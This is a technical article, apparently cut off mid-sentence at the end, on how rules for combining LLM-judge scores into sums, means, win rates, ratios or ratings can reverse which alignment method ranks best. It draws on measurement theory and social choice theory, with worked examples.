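# How combining judge scores into wins, ratios or sums changes which alignment method comes out best

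## Judges, verdicts and the ways of combining them

Language models are easy to compare on tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic problems or computer programs that must pass tests. Most requests, like explaining a lease or softening an angry email, have many acceptable answers, so someone has to read the replies to find out which is best.

A judge is a person or an AI model that reads systems' answers and gives verdicts on them. A verdict is either a score for one answer or a preference between two. An evaluation collects thousands of verdicts and uses an aggregation rule to combine them into one number per system. Two aggregation rules applied to the same verdicts can put different systems first.

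### Kinds of verdict

The simplest verdict is a score for a single answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical instruction, in which the judge reads a question and a response, reasons step by step, and ends with a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The judge prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 and asks for the number alone. Coarse scales produce many equal scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had AI judges score pairs of answers from 1 to 9, where one answer in each pair was already labeled as better. Based on each judge's most likely score, GPT-4o rated the two answers equal in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 35%.

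A judge can also compare two answers side by side and choose the better one, usually with the option of a tie. AI judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues showed the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with an AI judge, does the same.

Arena-Hard's judge also rates how strong the preference is, picking one of five labels that run from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight preference as one win and a tie as half a win, while Yorke's own analysis spaces the five labels equally. The labels themselves don't favour either method, so turning them into numbers involves a choice even before any averaging.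 Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that five-label verdicts nearly always led to rankings further from those of human voters than a plain choice between two answers did.

In a hybrid method, the judge sees two answers together and scores each one. The team behind Vicuna, an early open chatbot, used this method in March 2023. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* announcement, GPT-4 compared two chatbots at a time on 80 questions and scored each answer out of ten. Vicuna's answers totalled 704 points when paired with those of Alpaca, a weaker model, and 638 when paired with ChatGPT's. A score given this way partly reflects how the answer compares with the other one, regardless of how the prompt is worded.

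Human judges work at very different speeds. On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking. By February 2026 Arena had more than 5 million votes. The experts in OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from real professional work, needed over an hour per comparison. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, report that these experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, while an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. An AI judge is far cheaper and, on this evidence, agrees with a human expert almost as often as another expert does.

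Many current evaluations mix several kinds of verdict. In AA-Briefcase, an office-work test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, AI judges mark each submission against pass-or-fail criteria and also choose the better of two submissions on the quality of analysis and presentation. The firm merges these verdicts into one rating, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

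### Why researchers compare alignment methods this way

An alignment method is a training procedure meant to make a model behave as people want. Training on internet text makes a model fluent, but Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that fluent text need not be what people prefer to read. An alignment method adjusts the fluent model, typically using records of which answers people or AI judges preferred. The result is a new policy, meaning the trained model viewed as a rule for answering prompts. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the methods into families. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known approach, an algorithm such as PPO trains the policy to earn a high reward from a learned scoring model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a scoring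 model. The GRPO family works with groups of answers at once.

Alignment methods aim to produce answers that people prefer, so no answer key can settle which method succeeded. Researchers therefore train the same starting model with each method, collect replies to the same prompts and give them to a judge. Their choice of opponent varies. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), GPT-4 compared each trained model with the version from before preference training. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) includes a full table of methods compared with one another. Public benchmarks with a fixed outside opponent, such as Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval 2, are more common, and the margins on them can be small. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that on AlpacaEval 2 its new method, CPO, won 25.15% of comparisons and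 DPO won 24.60%. When the gap is about half a percentage point, a modest change in how wins are combined could change which method comes out ahead.

### The aggregation rules

In the formulas below, s(i, j) is the score of system i on prompt j, and m is the number of prompts.

| Rule | In one line | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | All the points a system collects | Σⱼ s(i, j) |
| Mean score | The sum divided by the number of prompts | Σⱼ s(i, j) / m |
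| Median | The middle score, with the scores in order of size | middle value of s(i, 1), …, s(i, m) |
| Geometric mean | The m-th root of the product of the scores | [s(i, 1) × … × s(i, m)]^(1/m) |
| Ratio to a reference | A system's sum as a share of the sum of a reference system r | Σⱼ s(i, j) / Σⱼ s(r, j) |
| Win rate | The share of comparisons a system wins; t is the stated value of a tie, often ½ | (wins + t × ties) / comparisons |
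| Elo rating | A rating R that moves after each comparison by the gap between actual and expected result; K sets the step size | new R = R + K × (result − expected result) |
| Bradley–Terry rating | One strength θ per system, chosen to fit all the comparisons at once | P(i beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θₖ)) |

The sum and the mean rank systems in the same order when every system answers the same prompts. An evaluator can compute a win rate from scores as well as from direct preferences, by counting the system with the higher score on each prompt as the winner.

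Comparing 20 systems with one another on 500 prompts, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, takes 190,000 verdicts, whereas scoring every answer once takes 10,000. To reduce the number of comparisons, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every system with an anchor, which is a single fixed system. If the anchor is not one of the 20, this takes 20,000 verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system joining an existing leaderboard then needs to be compared only with the anchor, not with every other system.

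Elo and Bradley–Terry both turn comparisons into ratings that predict which system will beat which. Gao and colleagues left Elo out of their experiments because its results depend on the order in which the comparisons arrive. Arena uses Bradley–Terry. The appendix to *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, proves that Bradley–Terry, win rate and average rank all give the same order if every system meets every other equally often. Bradley–Terry and win rate can give different orders when some systems have had harder opponents, because Bradley–Terry gives more credit for beating a strong rival. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, reports both numbers and warns readers of small differences in rank.

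The choice of rule can change how close two models appear even when their order stays the same. LMSYS reported one set of GPT-4 scores in two ways, both of which put Vicuna behind ChatGPT. Vicuna's total was 638 points against ChatGPT's 693, a ratio of 92%, and the announcement's title included the phrase "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with an asterisk because the test was informal. Question by question, Vicuna did as well as ChatGPT or better on 45% of the prompts and lost on the other 55%.

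### Three methods and five prompts

The order of the methods can also change. Suppose a judge scores three alignment methods from 1 to 10 on five prompts. The scores are invented to make the disagreement as clear as possible.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Prompt 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Prompt 5 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| **Sum** | **32** | 30 | 27 |
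| **Wins out of 10** | 4 | 5 | **6** |
| **Geometric mean** | 5.49 | **6.00** | 4.99 |

A has the highest sum, followed by B and then C. To count wins, we compare each method with the other two on all five prompts, which gives ten comparisons per method. C beats both rivals on prompts 3, 4 and 5 and loses to both on prompts 1 and 2, for six wins. B beats A on three prompts and C on two, for five wins. A beats both rivals on prompts 1 and 2 but loses to both on the rest, for four wins. Counting wins therefore ranks the methods C, B, A, the reverse of their order by sum. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the same ranking as the win counts, because every pair of methods is compared equally often. So would the medians, which are 7 for C, 6 for B and 5 for A.

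The reversal happens because a win count ignores the size of each gap. A beats B by four points on each of the first two prompts and then loses by one, one and four, so it finishes two points ahead despite losing three of the five prompts. C beats B by one point on three prompts and loses by three on the other two, so it wins more prompts but finishes three points behind.

B has the highest geometric mean, followed by A and then C. A very low score sharply lowers a geometric mean because the scores are multiplied, and A scored only 2 on prompt 5. If A had scored 4 there, its geometric mean would have been 6.31, the highest of the three, but its number of wins would have been the same.

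Each of the three rules gives a different winner from the same fifteen undisputed numbers. Is one of the rules correct, or does each suit a different question?

Zhang and Ranganath come closest to saying that one way of combining verdicts is correct. They start from data in which judges only choose between two answers, and they require that an evaluation reward preferred answers and weight each prompt and answer by how often it occurs. They prove that the only evaluations that meet these requirements are forms of the win rate against some chosen opponent. The judge in the example gave scores, so this proof doesn't settle the choice, though it seems to favor C. It doesn't address whether the distance between a 6 and a 10 is worth keeping, which depends on what kind of scale the judge is using.

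One of the University of Michigan researchers who compared several rating systems for AI leaderboards says "There's no single right answer" in *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The example makes this view plausible. Someone who wants the most total quality over many prompts, and who trusts the points, has a reason to pick A. C suits someone who will ask one question and wants the reply most likely to beat a rival's, and B suits someone who needs to avoid a terrible answer. If this view is right, the best method depends on the purpose.

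### A change of rule and a change of data

Rankings also change for reasons unrelated to the aggregation rule. A different judge, different prompts or a rerun of the same test produces new verdicts, which can change the order under any rule. Isolating the rule's effect requires keeping the same verdicts and changing only how they are combined, as in the example. Any resulting change in order is a ranking reversal due to the rule.

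Published comparisons often change several things at once. GDPval reports how often human experts judge a model's work to be as good as or better than a human professional's. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the same 220 tasks in which a panel of AI judges compares the submissions, and publishes Elo ratings anchored to a particular model. If two systems swap places between the two lists, the cause may be the rule for combining verdicts, the judges or the opponents. The firm's revision of AA-Briefcase allows a much cleaner comparison because version 1.1 changed only the way it fits the ratings. The ratings shifted, but the order stayed largely the same.

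Random variation in a judge's verdicts can change a model's rank. Yorke kept two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts fixed and had the same version of GPT-4.1 judge them three times under identical instructions. From one run to another, 21.2% of prompts changed between win, loss and tie. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about a point. That was still enough to move one of the models, GPT-4.1 mini, from 11th to 7th and back to 11th in a field of 28, because several other models scored within about two points of it. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge hardly changed the overall score, while using Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by about four points.

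A ranking based on many votes can still be fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched Chatbot Arena data for the most influential votes and found that deleting two of 57,477 changed the top model. Both were losses by a leading version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Only the votes changed, not the rule for combining them. This is a worst case, because the search looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. Beside each rank, it also shows the best and worst rank that the statistical uncertainty allows.

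Gao and colleagues did the most to separate the causes. They ranked 18 systems repeatedly, varying the prompts, the judge, the kind of verdict and the aggregation rule. They compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. When they used Arena-Hard's prompts, had the judge simply choose between two answers and combined the verdicts with a Bradley–Terry fit, replacing GPT-4o as judge with the small model Mistral 7B (version 0.3) cut the correlation from 0.94 to 0.41. With Qwen 2.5 72B as judge, the correlation was 0.84 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.49 on AlpacaEval's.

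The rule for combining scores could matter about as much. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, averaging its scores gave a correlation of 0.56 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, and turning the same scores into wins gave 0.88. Gao and colleagues attribute this to judges that give nearly every answer a similar score, so that the averages bunch together while prompt-by-prompt comparisons keep the small differences. That explanation is plausible for Llama but incomplete, because when Mixtral 8x7B scored the answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, the mean gave 0.67 and wins gave only 0.27. Chatbot Arena's ranking is also not a neutral standard, since it is built from pairwise votes and a Bradley–Terry fit.

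## Adding and averaging scores, and what the scale must mean

Method A had the higher total score in the example because the judge gave it a 10 and B a 6 on two prompts. Its lead is real only if those two gaps together are worth more than the three gaps in B's favor on other prompts, and a judge's instructions don't guarantee that. A judge told to score from 1 to 10 may treat the step from 9 to 10 as trivial and the step from 6 to 7 as the difference between a useless reply and a useful one.

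### Scale types and meaningful statements

Psychologists had already faced this problem. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to settle the matter by classifying scales according to how their numbers can be changed without changing what they mean.

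| Scale type | Permitted relabellings | Example | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Which of two things has more |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Which of two differences is larger |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | How many times as much |

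On this view, a statistic suits a scale if it remains valid under every relabelling the scale permits. The item at the median stays there under any relabelling that keeps the order, but the mean needs an interval scale. Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists used were only ordinal.

Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, applies the idea to whole statements. A statement about numbers is meaningful if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. "Today was five percent hotter than yesterday" is meaningless because it can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. "I weigh 1,000 times as much as the Statue of Liberty" is meaningful, even though it is false, because it is false in every unit.

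"A has a higher mean than B" is meaningful on an interval scale. If an evaluator multiplies every score by a positive number *a* and adds *b*, each sum over five prompts becomes *a* times the old sum plus 5*b*, so the order can't change. Replacing each score *x* in the example with 10*x* − 10 gives sums of 270, 250 and 220. On an ordinal scale, any rescaling that preserves the order of individual scores is allowed, and some of these can make the statement false.

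### Relabelling the example

Taking the square root of every score keeps the ranking on each prompt but shrinks the gaps between high scores more than the gaps between low ones. The other relabelling below replaces 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10.

| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of original scores | **32** | 30 | 27 | A, B, C |
| Sum of square roots | 12.21 | **12.25** | 11.40 | B, A, C |
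| Sum after relabelling | 27 | 20 | **31** | C, A, B |
| Wins out of 10, in all three cases | 4 | 5 | **6** | C, B, A |

Each method leads once, even though the reply the judge scores higher on each prompt never changes. The win counts stay the same because a win depends only on the order of the scores on that prompt.

The last set of labels stretches the step from 6 to 7 to five points, and some real scales have a step like that. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) analyses a nine-point scale on which workers rated AI replies to tasks from their own occupations. A 7 means the reply is just good enough to use without edits, so the step from 6 to 7 matters most to someone who wants to send replies as they are.

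It is possible to work out exactly how unequal the steps must be before the winner changes. Write *f*(*x*) for the real value of a score of *x*. A's total is higher than B's if and only if

2[*f*(10) − *f*(6)] > 3[*f*(6) − *f*(5)] + [*f*(5) − *f*(2)].

With equal steps, the left side is 8 and the right side is 6. If we take square roots of the scores, the two sides become about 1.43 and 1.46, which puts B slightly ahead. So an evaluator who prefers A to B needs to believe only that the distance from 6 to 10 is large enough to satisfy the inequality, not that all the steps are equal.

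Some comparisons of means hold under every relabelling. If one system has at least as large a share of its scores at or above each level of the scale as another system has, its mean can't be lower. If each system has the larger share at some level, some relabelling reverses the means. This is the case for A and B. All of B's scores are 6 or more, compared with two of A's five, but only A has scores of 7 or more. This check needs only the scores, and it would show readers which leads in a table of mean scores depend on the spacing of the scale.

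### One unit for every prompt

Adding scores across prompts requires a point to be worth the same on every prompt, as well as at every level of the scale within a prompt. Suppose a point on prompt 5 is worth twice as much as a point elsewhere, perhaps because the judge used a narrow range there. Doubling the scores on that prompt gives B 36 points and A and C 34 each.

Differences in the zero point between prompts, by contrast, don't change the ranking as long as the same judge scores every system on a prompt by the same standard. If the judge finds prompt 5 easy and gives every system three extra points, all three sums rise by three. But if a more generous judge, who gives one point more per prompt, scores only C, then C's total rises from 27 to 32 and ties with A's.

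Medians have the opposite weakness. Their order doesn't change under any relabelling that applies to all prompts alike, so C stays first in every version of the table above. But the median can come from a different prompt for each system, so shifting the scores on a few prompts can change the ranking. Adding three points to every score on prompts 3 and 4 changes the medians from 5, 6 and 7 to 8 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C. A moves from last to first, while the sums and the win counts keep their order. Nearly all evaluations have some questions that are easier than others, so this is a serious objection to using the median to deal with a doubtful scale.

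Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, studied which rules for merging several numbers into one are possible once the scale types are fixed. They ask two modest things of a merging rule *F*: if all the numbers are equal, the result is that number, and the order in which the numbers arrive makes no difference. Suppose first that the numbers come from interval scales with one common unit and separate zero points, and that the result should also form an interval scale. Then a permitted relabelling of the inputs must amount to a permitted relabelling of the result:

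*F*(α*a*₁ + β₁, …, α*a*ₙ + βₙ) = *P* × *F*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) + *Q*,

where *P* is positive, and *P* and *Q* may depend on α and the βs but not on the scores. As Roberts explains, the only solutions are weighted sums plus a constant. The two modest requirements then make all the weights equal and the constant zero, which leaves the arithmetic mean.

If the scores are instead positive and come from ratio scales with unrelated units, the geometric mean is the only continuous rule that meets the corresponding conditions. If the scores are ordinal and share one scale, essentially the only rules left are those that pick a score by its rank, such as the minimum, the maximum or the median of an odd number of scores. An evaluator can still count wins even if each prompt's scores may be relabelled in a different order-preserving way.

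These theorems are the best formal argument for averaging. They show that the mean is the right rule for a judge whose scoring steps stay the same size and who finds some prompts easier than others, but not that any actual judge is like this.

### The same problem in welfare economics

Economists face the same problem when they compare social arrangements, with people in place of prompts and each person's welfare in place of a score. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that rankings alone can't yield a collective ranking that meets a short list of plausible conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen responded that ordinal preferences contain too little information for social decisions. In 1970 he proposed a framework that starts with numbers for each person and specifies which comparisons between people those numbers support. d'Aspremont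 and Gevers (2002) note in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that the numbers need not be utilities and that the framework also works for decisions with several objectives. This makes it well suited to judge scores on many prompts.

Adding up welfare requires a unit that means the same for everyone. It doesn't require a common zero, because each person's starting level cancels out when options are compared by their total gains and losses. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) survey the derivations of this utilitarian rule. An evaluator who averages scores makes the utilitarian assumption that a one-point gain on a legal question makes up for a one-point loss on a poem.

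Far fewer rules are available when scores have no common unit. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Tsui and Weymark, 1997) considers continuous rules that rank one option above another if everyone is better off, and whose rankings don't change when one person's numbers are multiplied by a positive constant. If all the numbers are positive, such a rule must rank options by a product of powers, *u*₁^*c*₁ × … × *u*ₙ^*c*ₙ, which is a weighted form of the geometric mean. If negative numbers are also allowed, the rule must rank options by one person's numbers alone. In an evaluation scored from −3 to 3 with no common unit across prompts, the whole ranking would therefore depend on a single prompt.

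*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a shorter proof of the negative result, and two prompts are enough to illustrate the proof.

1. Compare every system with a reference that scores 0 on both prompts. Rescaling each prompt separately can turn any system that is positive on prompt 1 and negative on prompt 2 into any other such system, and it leaves the reference alone. All of these systems must therefore fall on the same side of the reference.
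2. Suppose they all rank below it, and that systems with the opposite signs do too. A system scoring (0, −1) then also ranks below the reference. By continuity it ranks below some system (−*d*, 0) that is close enough to the reference, and (−*d*, 0) in turn ranks below some (0, −*e*).
3. Multiply the scores on prompt 2 by *e*. This turns (0, −1) into (0, −*e*) and doesn't affect (−*d*, 0), so (0, −*e*) must rank below (−*d*, 0). Step 2 had them the other way round.

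The supposition is therefore false, and a positive score on one of the prompts outweighs any negative score on the other. Nebel then extends this result to show that the scores on that prompt decide all comparisons.

*Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* similarly shows that if groups of people have independent scales, the opinions of a single group determine the order. A benchmark that gives its coding prompts to one judge and its writing prompts to another, with nothing to link the two scales, has much the same problem. When evaluators add such scores, they decide how much a point from one judge is worth relative to a point from the other, usually without saying so.

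### How AI judges use their numbers

An AI judge that uses a scale properly would treat the numbers as labels for levels of quality. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by keeping every description of quality but reversing the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then converted the scores back to the normal scale. They also ran each judge twice on the normal scale to account for ordinary inconsistency.

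Kim and colleagues tried seven judges on five benchmarks. In 34 of the 35 combinations, the judge's original scores agreed less with its scores on a reversed scale than with its scores on a plain rerun. On a set of summaries, GPT-4o mini gave the same score 90% of the time when rerun and 65% when the scale was reversed. On another benchmark, BiGGen-Bench, the reversal changed the top system for two of the seven judges. Some of that may be rerun noise, as they acknowledge, but the way a scale is numbered clearly affects the scores a judge gives. The length of the scale matters too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5.

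Judges also differ widely in where they place their scores. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge set-ups from six model families with 4,501 ratings by workers. Twenty-nine of the set-ups gave lower scores than the workers on average, and four gave higher scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.23 points below the workers on the nine-point scale. Workers found 61.1% of the replies acceptable, while the judges found between 3.0% and 97.9% of the same replies acceptable.

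A judge's skill at ordering replies was a poor predictor of how high or low its scores were. Opus and one fine-tuned judge each agreed with the workers on how to order roughly 60% of reply pairs, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. A constant error like this cancels out when one judge scores every system on the same prompts, but it still affects a claim that a system produces acceptable work 60% of the time, or a leaderboard that mixes scores from different judges.

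Bunched scores are harder to defend. Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly every reply the same score, so it ranked one reply above the other in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had ranked. GPT-OSS 120B, scoring one reply at a time, came closest to the workers' mean, within 0.12 points, but it didn't use the scale as they did. Its scores clustered near the threshold, and it accepted 78.4% of the replies.

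A new version of a judge can use a different scale. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, including across four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model. Accuracy on pairs of answers changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about win counts but much less so about averages, because accuracy on pairs can hold steady while the level of the scores moves, as the comparison of Opus with the fine-tuned judge shows. Scores from the same model can also shift when the prompt changes. When Lyu and Thompson's fine-tuned judge went from scoring replies singly to scoring about five together, with worked examples in the prompt, its average error moved from 1.21 points too high to 0.65 points too low. A gap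 of that size between an old leaderboard entry and a new one could be entirely due to the prompt.

### The mean or the most likely score

Before an AI judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and an evaluator with access to those probabilities can summarise them in several ways. For one answer, the judge might assign a probability of 40% to a score of 7, 35% to 8 and 25% to 9. For another, it might assign 45% to 7, 30% to 6 and 25% to 5. The most likely score, or mode, is 7 for both answers, but the means are 7.85 and 6.2.

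Wang and colleagues found that the mean picked the better answer more accurately than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also tried the median and the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a score drawn at random for the first answer is higher than one drawn for the second, minus the chance that it is lower. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, for judges that scored each answer separately and without written reasoning.

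| Summary of the judge's probabilities | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Probability of superiority | 87.8% | 78.9% |

The last row suggests that the mean's success is not evidence that judges' scores form an interval scale. The probability of superiority does almost exactly as well as the mean, yet it uses only the order of the scores, so relabelling them without changing their order cannot affect it. Most of the gain seems to come from using the whole distribution. The mode and the median discard the judge's slight leanings and produce many ties. When GPT-4o's modes were equal, comparing its means still gave the right answer 72% of the time.

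Asking the judge to reason in writing before it scores removes much of this information, because once the reasoning has settled on one view, the judge puts nearly all the probability on one number. For GPT-4o, written reasoning cut the typical spread of the probabilities from about 10% of the scale's length to about 4%.

### When scores can reveal the true ranking

The judge errors discussed so far affect the spacing and level of scores. A judge can also put answers in the wrong category. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when it is still possible to recover the true ranking of systems, assuming unlimited data but no correct labels to check the judge against.

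With two levels, such as pass and fail, pass rates can rank systems correctly even when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge passes a share *h* of good answers and a smaller share *g* of bad ones, and that these shares are the same for every system. A system whose answers are good with frequency *q* then has an observed pass rate of *qh* + (1 − *q*)*g*. This rises with *q*, so the system with the higher observed pass rate is better. We can rank systems this way without knowing *h* or *g*, although we need both to recover the true pass rates.

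With three or more levels, the guarantee no longer holds. Vossler and colleagues prove this geometrically, but a made-up example also shows the difficulty. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two systems, X and Y.

| | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, as judged | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Y, as judged | 55 | 0 | 45 | **1.9** |
| X, if the judge is harsh on middling answers | 20 | 60 | 20 | **2.0** |
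| Y, if the judge is harsh on middling answers | 55 | 0 | 45 | 1.9 |

If the judge is accurate, Y is better. If the judge wrongly gives a 1 to a third of all answers that deserve a 2, then X produced 60 answers that deserve a 2, of which only 40 received one, and X is better. In both cases the judge applies the same rule to both systems. The scores are equally consistent with either case, so collecting more scores from the same judge would not show which is true.

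The theorem proves only that such pairs of systems exist. If two systems' scores are far enough apart, no plausible pattern of errors would reverse their order. The positive result also holds only if the judge makes the same kinds of error for every system, which isn't true of a judge that favours its own answers. Vossler and colleagues can relax this assumption if there are at least two judges and four systems.

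Reducing a finer scale to pass and fail still requires someone to choose the pass mark, and that choice can change the ranking. In the table of A, B and C, a pass mark of 6 puts B first with five passes, a pass mark of 7 puts C first with three, and a pass mark of 8 puts A first with two.

### The case for averaging

Most evaluators who collect scores still average them, and they have good reasons. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results" and thought that outlawing it would serve no good purpose. The resulting error is only as large as the inequality of the steps. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that people who apply Stevens's categories ignore both the early criticisms of them and decades of progress in data analysis. A flat ban on averages is too strict,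 because rough knowledge of the step sizes can be enough, as the inequality for A and B showed.

The mean is attractive mainly because it keeps the size of the gaps between scores, which a win count discards. If a very low score stands for a dangerous answer about medication, counting it as just another loss is a bad way to choose a method. But a judge's large gaps may not correspond to large differences in quality, so this needs testing. Even after Lyu and Thompson fitted the judges' scores to the workers' ratings, the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the rest is noise, since only one worker rated each reply. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces that noise, but it doesn't correct a judge's habitual misuse of the scale.

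Averages also have the advantage that, if the judge scores each answer alone, adding a fourth method can't change the order of A and B, because each method's mean depends only on its own scores. Adding a method can change their order in a count of wins over all rivals. When the judge sees several answers together, though, a method's scores can depend on the other answers, and so can its average. Vicuna's total depended on which chatbot's answers GPT-4 saw next to its own. When Lyu and Thompson's fine-tuned judge scored several replies together, its scores came close to simply ranking the replies within the group, so adding a strong reply would probably lower the others' scores.

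An evaluator can try to correct a bad scale by calibration, which means collecting human ratings for some replies and fitting a rising curve that converts the judge's scores into human ones. Lyu and Thompson found that this reduced the average error to at most 0.003 points for every set-up that had scored nearly all the replies. But when they estimated the share of acceptable replies by counting those with a corrected score of 7 or more, the estimate was still typically wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Fitting the chance of acceptance directly cut that error to 0.1 percentage points or less. A constant that ignored the judge did the same, so getting the overall share right is no evidence that the judge can tell good replies from bad.

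A calibration curve relabels the scores, so it can change which method has the highest mean. This is not a problem if the new numbers mean something. If each score becomes the probability that a person would accept the reply, the sum is the expected number of acceptable replies, so adding the scores needs no further justification. If each score becomes a predicted human rating from 1 to 9, the evaluator still has to ask whether the steps on the human scale are equal. Calibrating all prompts together also doesn't remove any differences in unit between them.

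Some repairs need no human ratings. Kim and colleagues averaged each judge's normal and reversed scores, which brought the judge closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, though usually by a small amount. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each system an ability θ, each prompt a difficulty δ and each judge a severity α, and it lets every step of the scale have its own threshold τ:

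log [P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

The model is valuable when judges of different severity score different systems, because it can separate a harsh judge from a weak system. But its unequal thresholds don't free its rankings from the assumption of equal steps. When the same judges score every system on the same prompts, the estimate of θ depends on a system's scores only through their sum, whatever the thresholds are. Fitted to the five prompts of the example, the model would rank A first, B second and C third.

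## Ratios of scores and the choice of reference

A total of 638 points means little to a reader who doesn't know how other systems did, so evaluators often report a total as a percentage of a familiar system's score. There are at least three ways to calculate this percentage, and they can rank the same systems differently.

### Three ways to calculate a percentage

The formulas use the same notation as before, with r for the reference system.

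| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ratio of sums | Σⱼ s(i, j) / Σⱼ s(r, j) |
| Mean of ratios | (1/m) × Σⱼ [s(i, j) / s(r, j)] |
| Geometric mean of ratios | (Πⱼ [s(i, j) / s(r, j)])^(1/m) |

The ratio of sums divides every system's total by the same positive number, so it always ranks systems in the same order as their sums. In the five-prompt example, A, B and C have 100%, 94% and 84% of A's total, or 119%, 111% and 100% of C's.

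The mean of ratios divides the two scores on each prompt, then averages the results. With A as the reference, B's ratios are 0.6, 0.6, 1.2, 1.2 and 3, which average 1.32.

| Reference | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.32 | **1.38** | C, B, A |
| B | **1.07** | 1.00 | 0.90 | A, B, C |
| C | **1.68** | 1.31 | 1.00 | A, B, C |

A moves from last to first when the reference changes, although every score stays the same. Dividing by the reference's score gives each prompt a weight of 1/s(r, j), so prompts on which the reference scored low count the most. With A as the reference, a point on prompt 5, where A scored 2, counts five times as much as a point on prompt 1, where A scored 10. B scored 6 on every prompt, so using B as the reference weights the prompts equally and gives the same figures as the ratio of sums.

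The table also has B at 1.32 times A and A at 1.07 times B, so each looks better when the other is the reference. The mean of ratios can produce this contradiction on other data too, because the average of some positive numbers multiplied by the average of their reciprocals is always at least 1, and equals 1 only if the numbers are all the same. If a new method averages 0.9 relative to an old one, the old one must average at least 1.11 relative to the new one. But if the new method averages 1.1, the old one may also average above 1 relative to the new one. The mean of ratios therefore favours the system that is not the reference, which is usually the one a researcher has just built.

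### The geometric mean and its price

The geometric mean of ratios avoids this problem. The product of the ratios is the product of the system's scores divided by the product of the reference's scores, so

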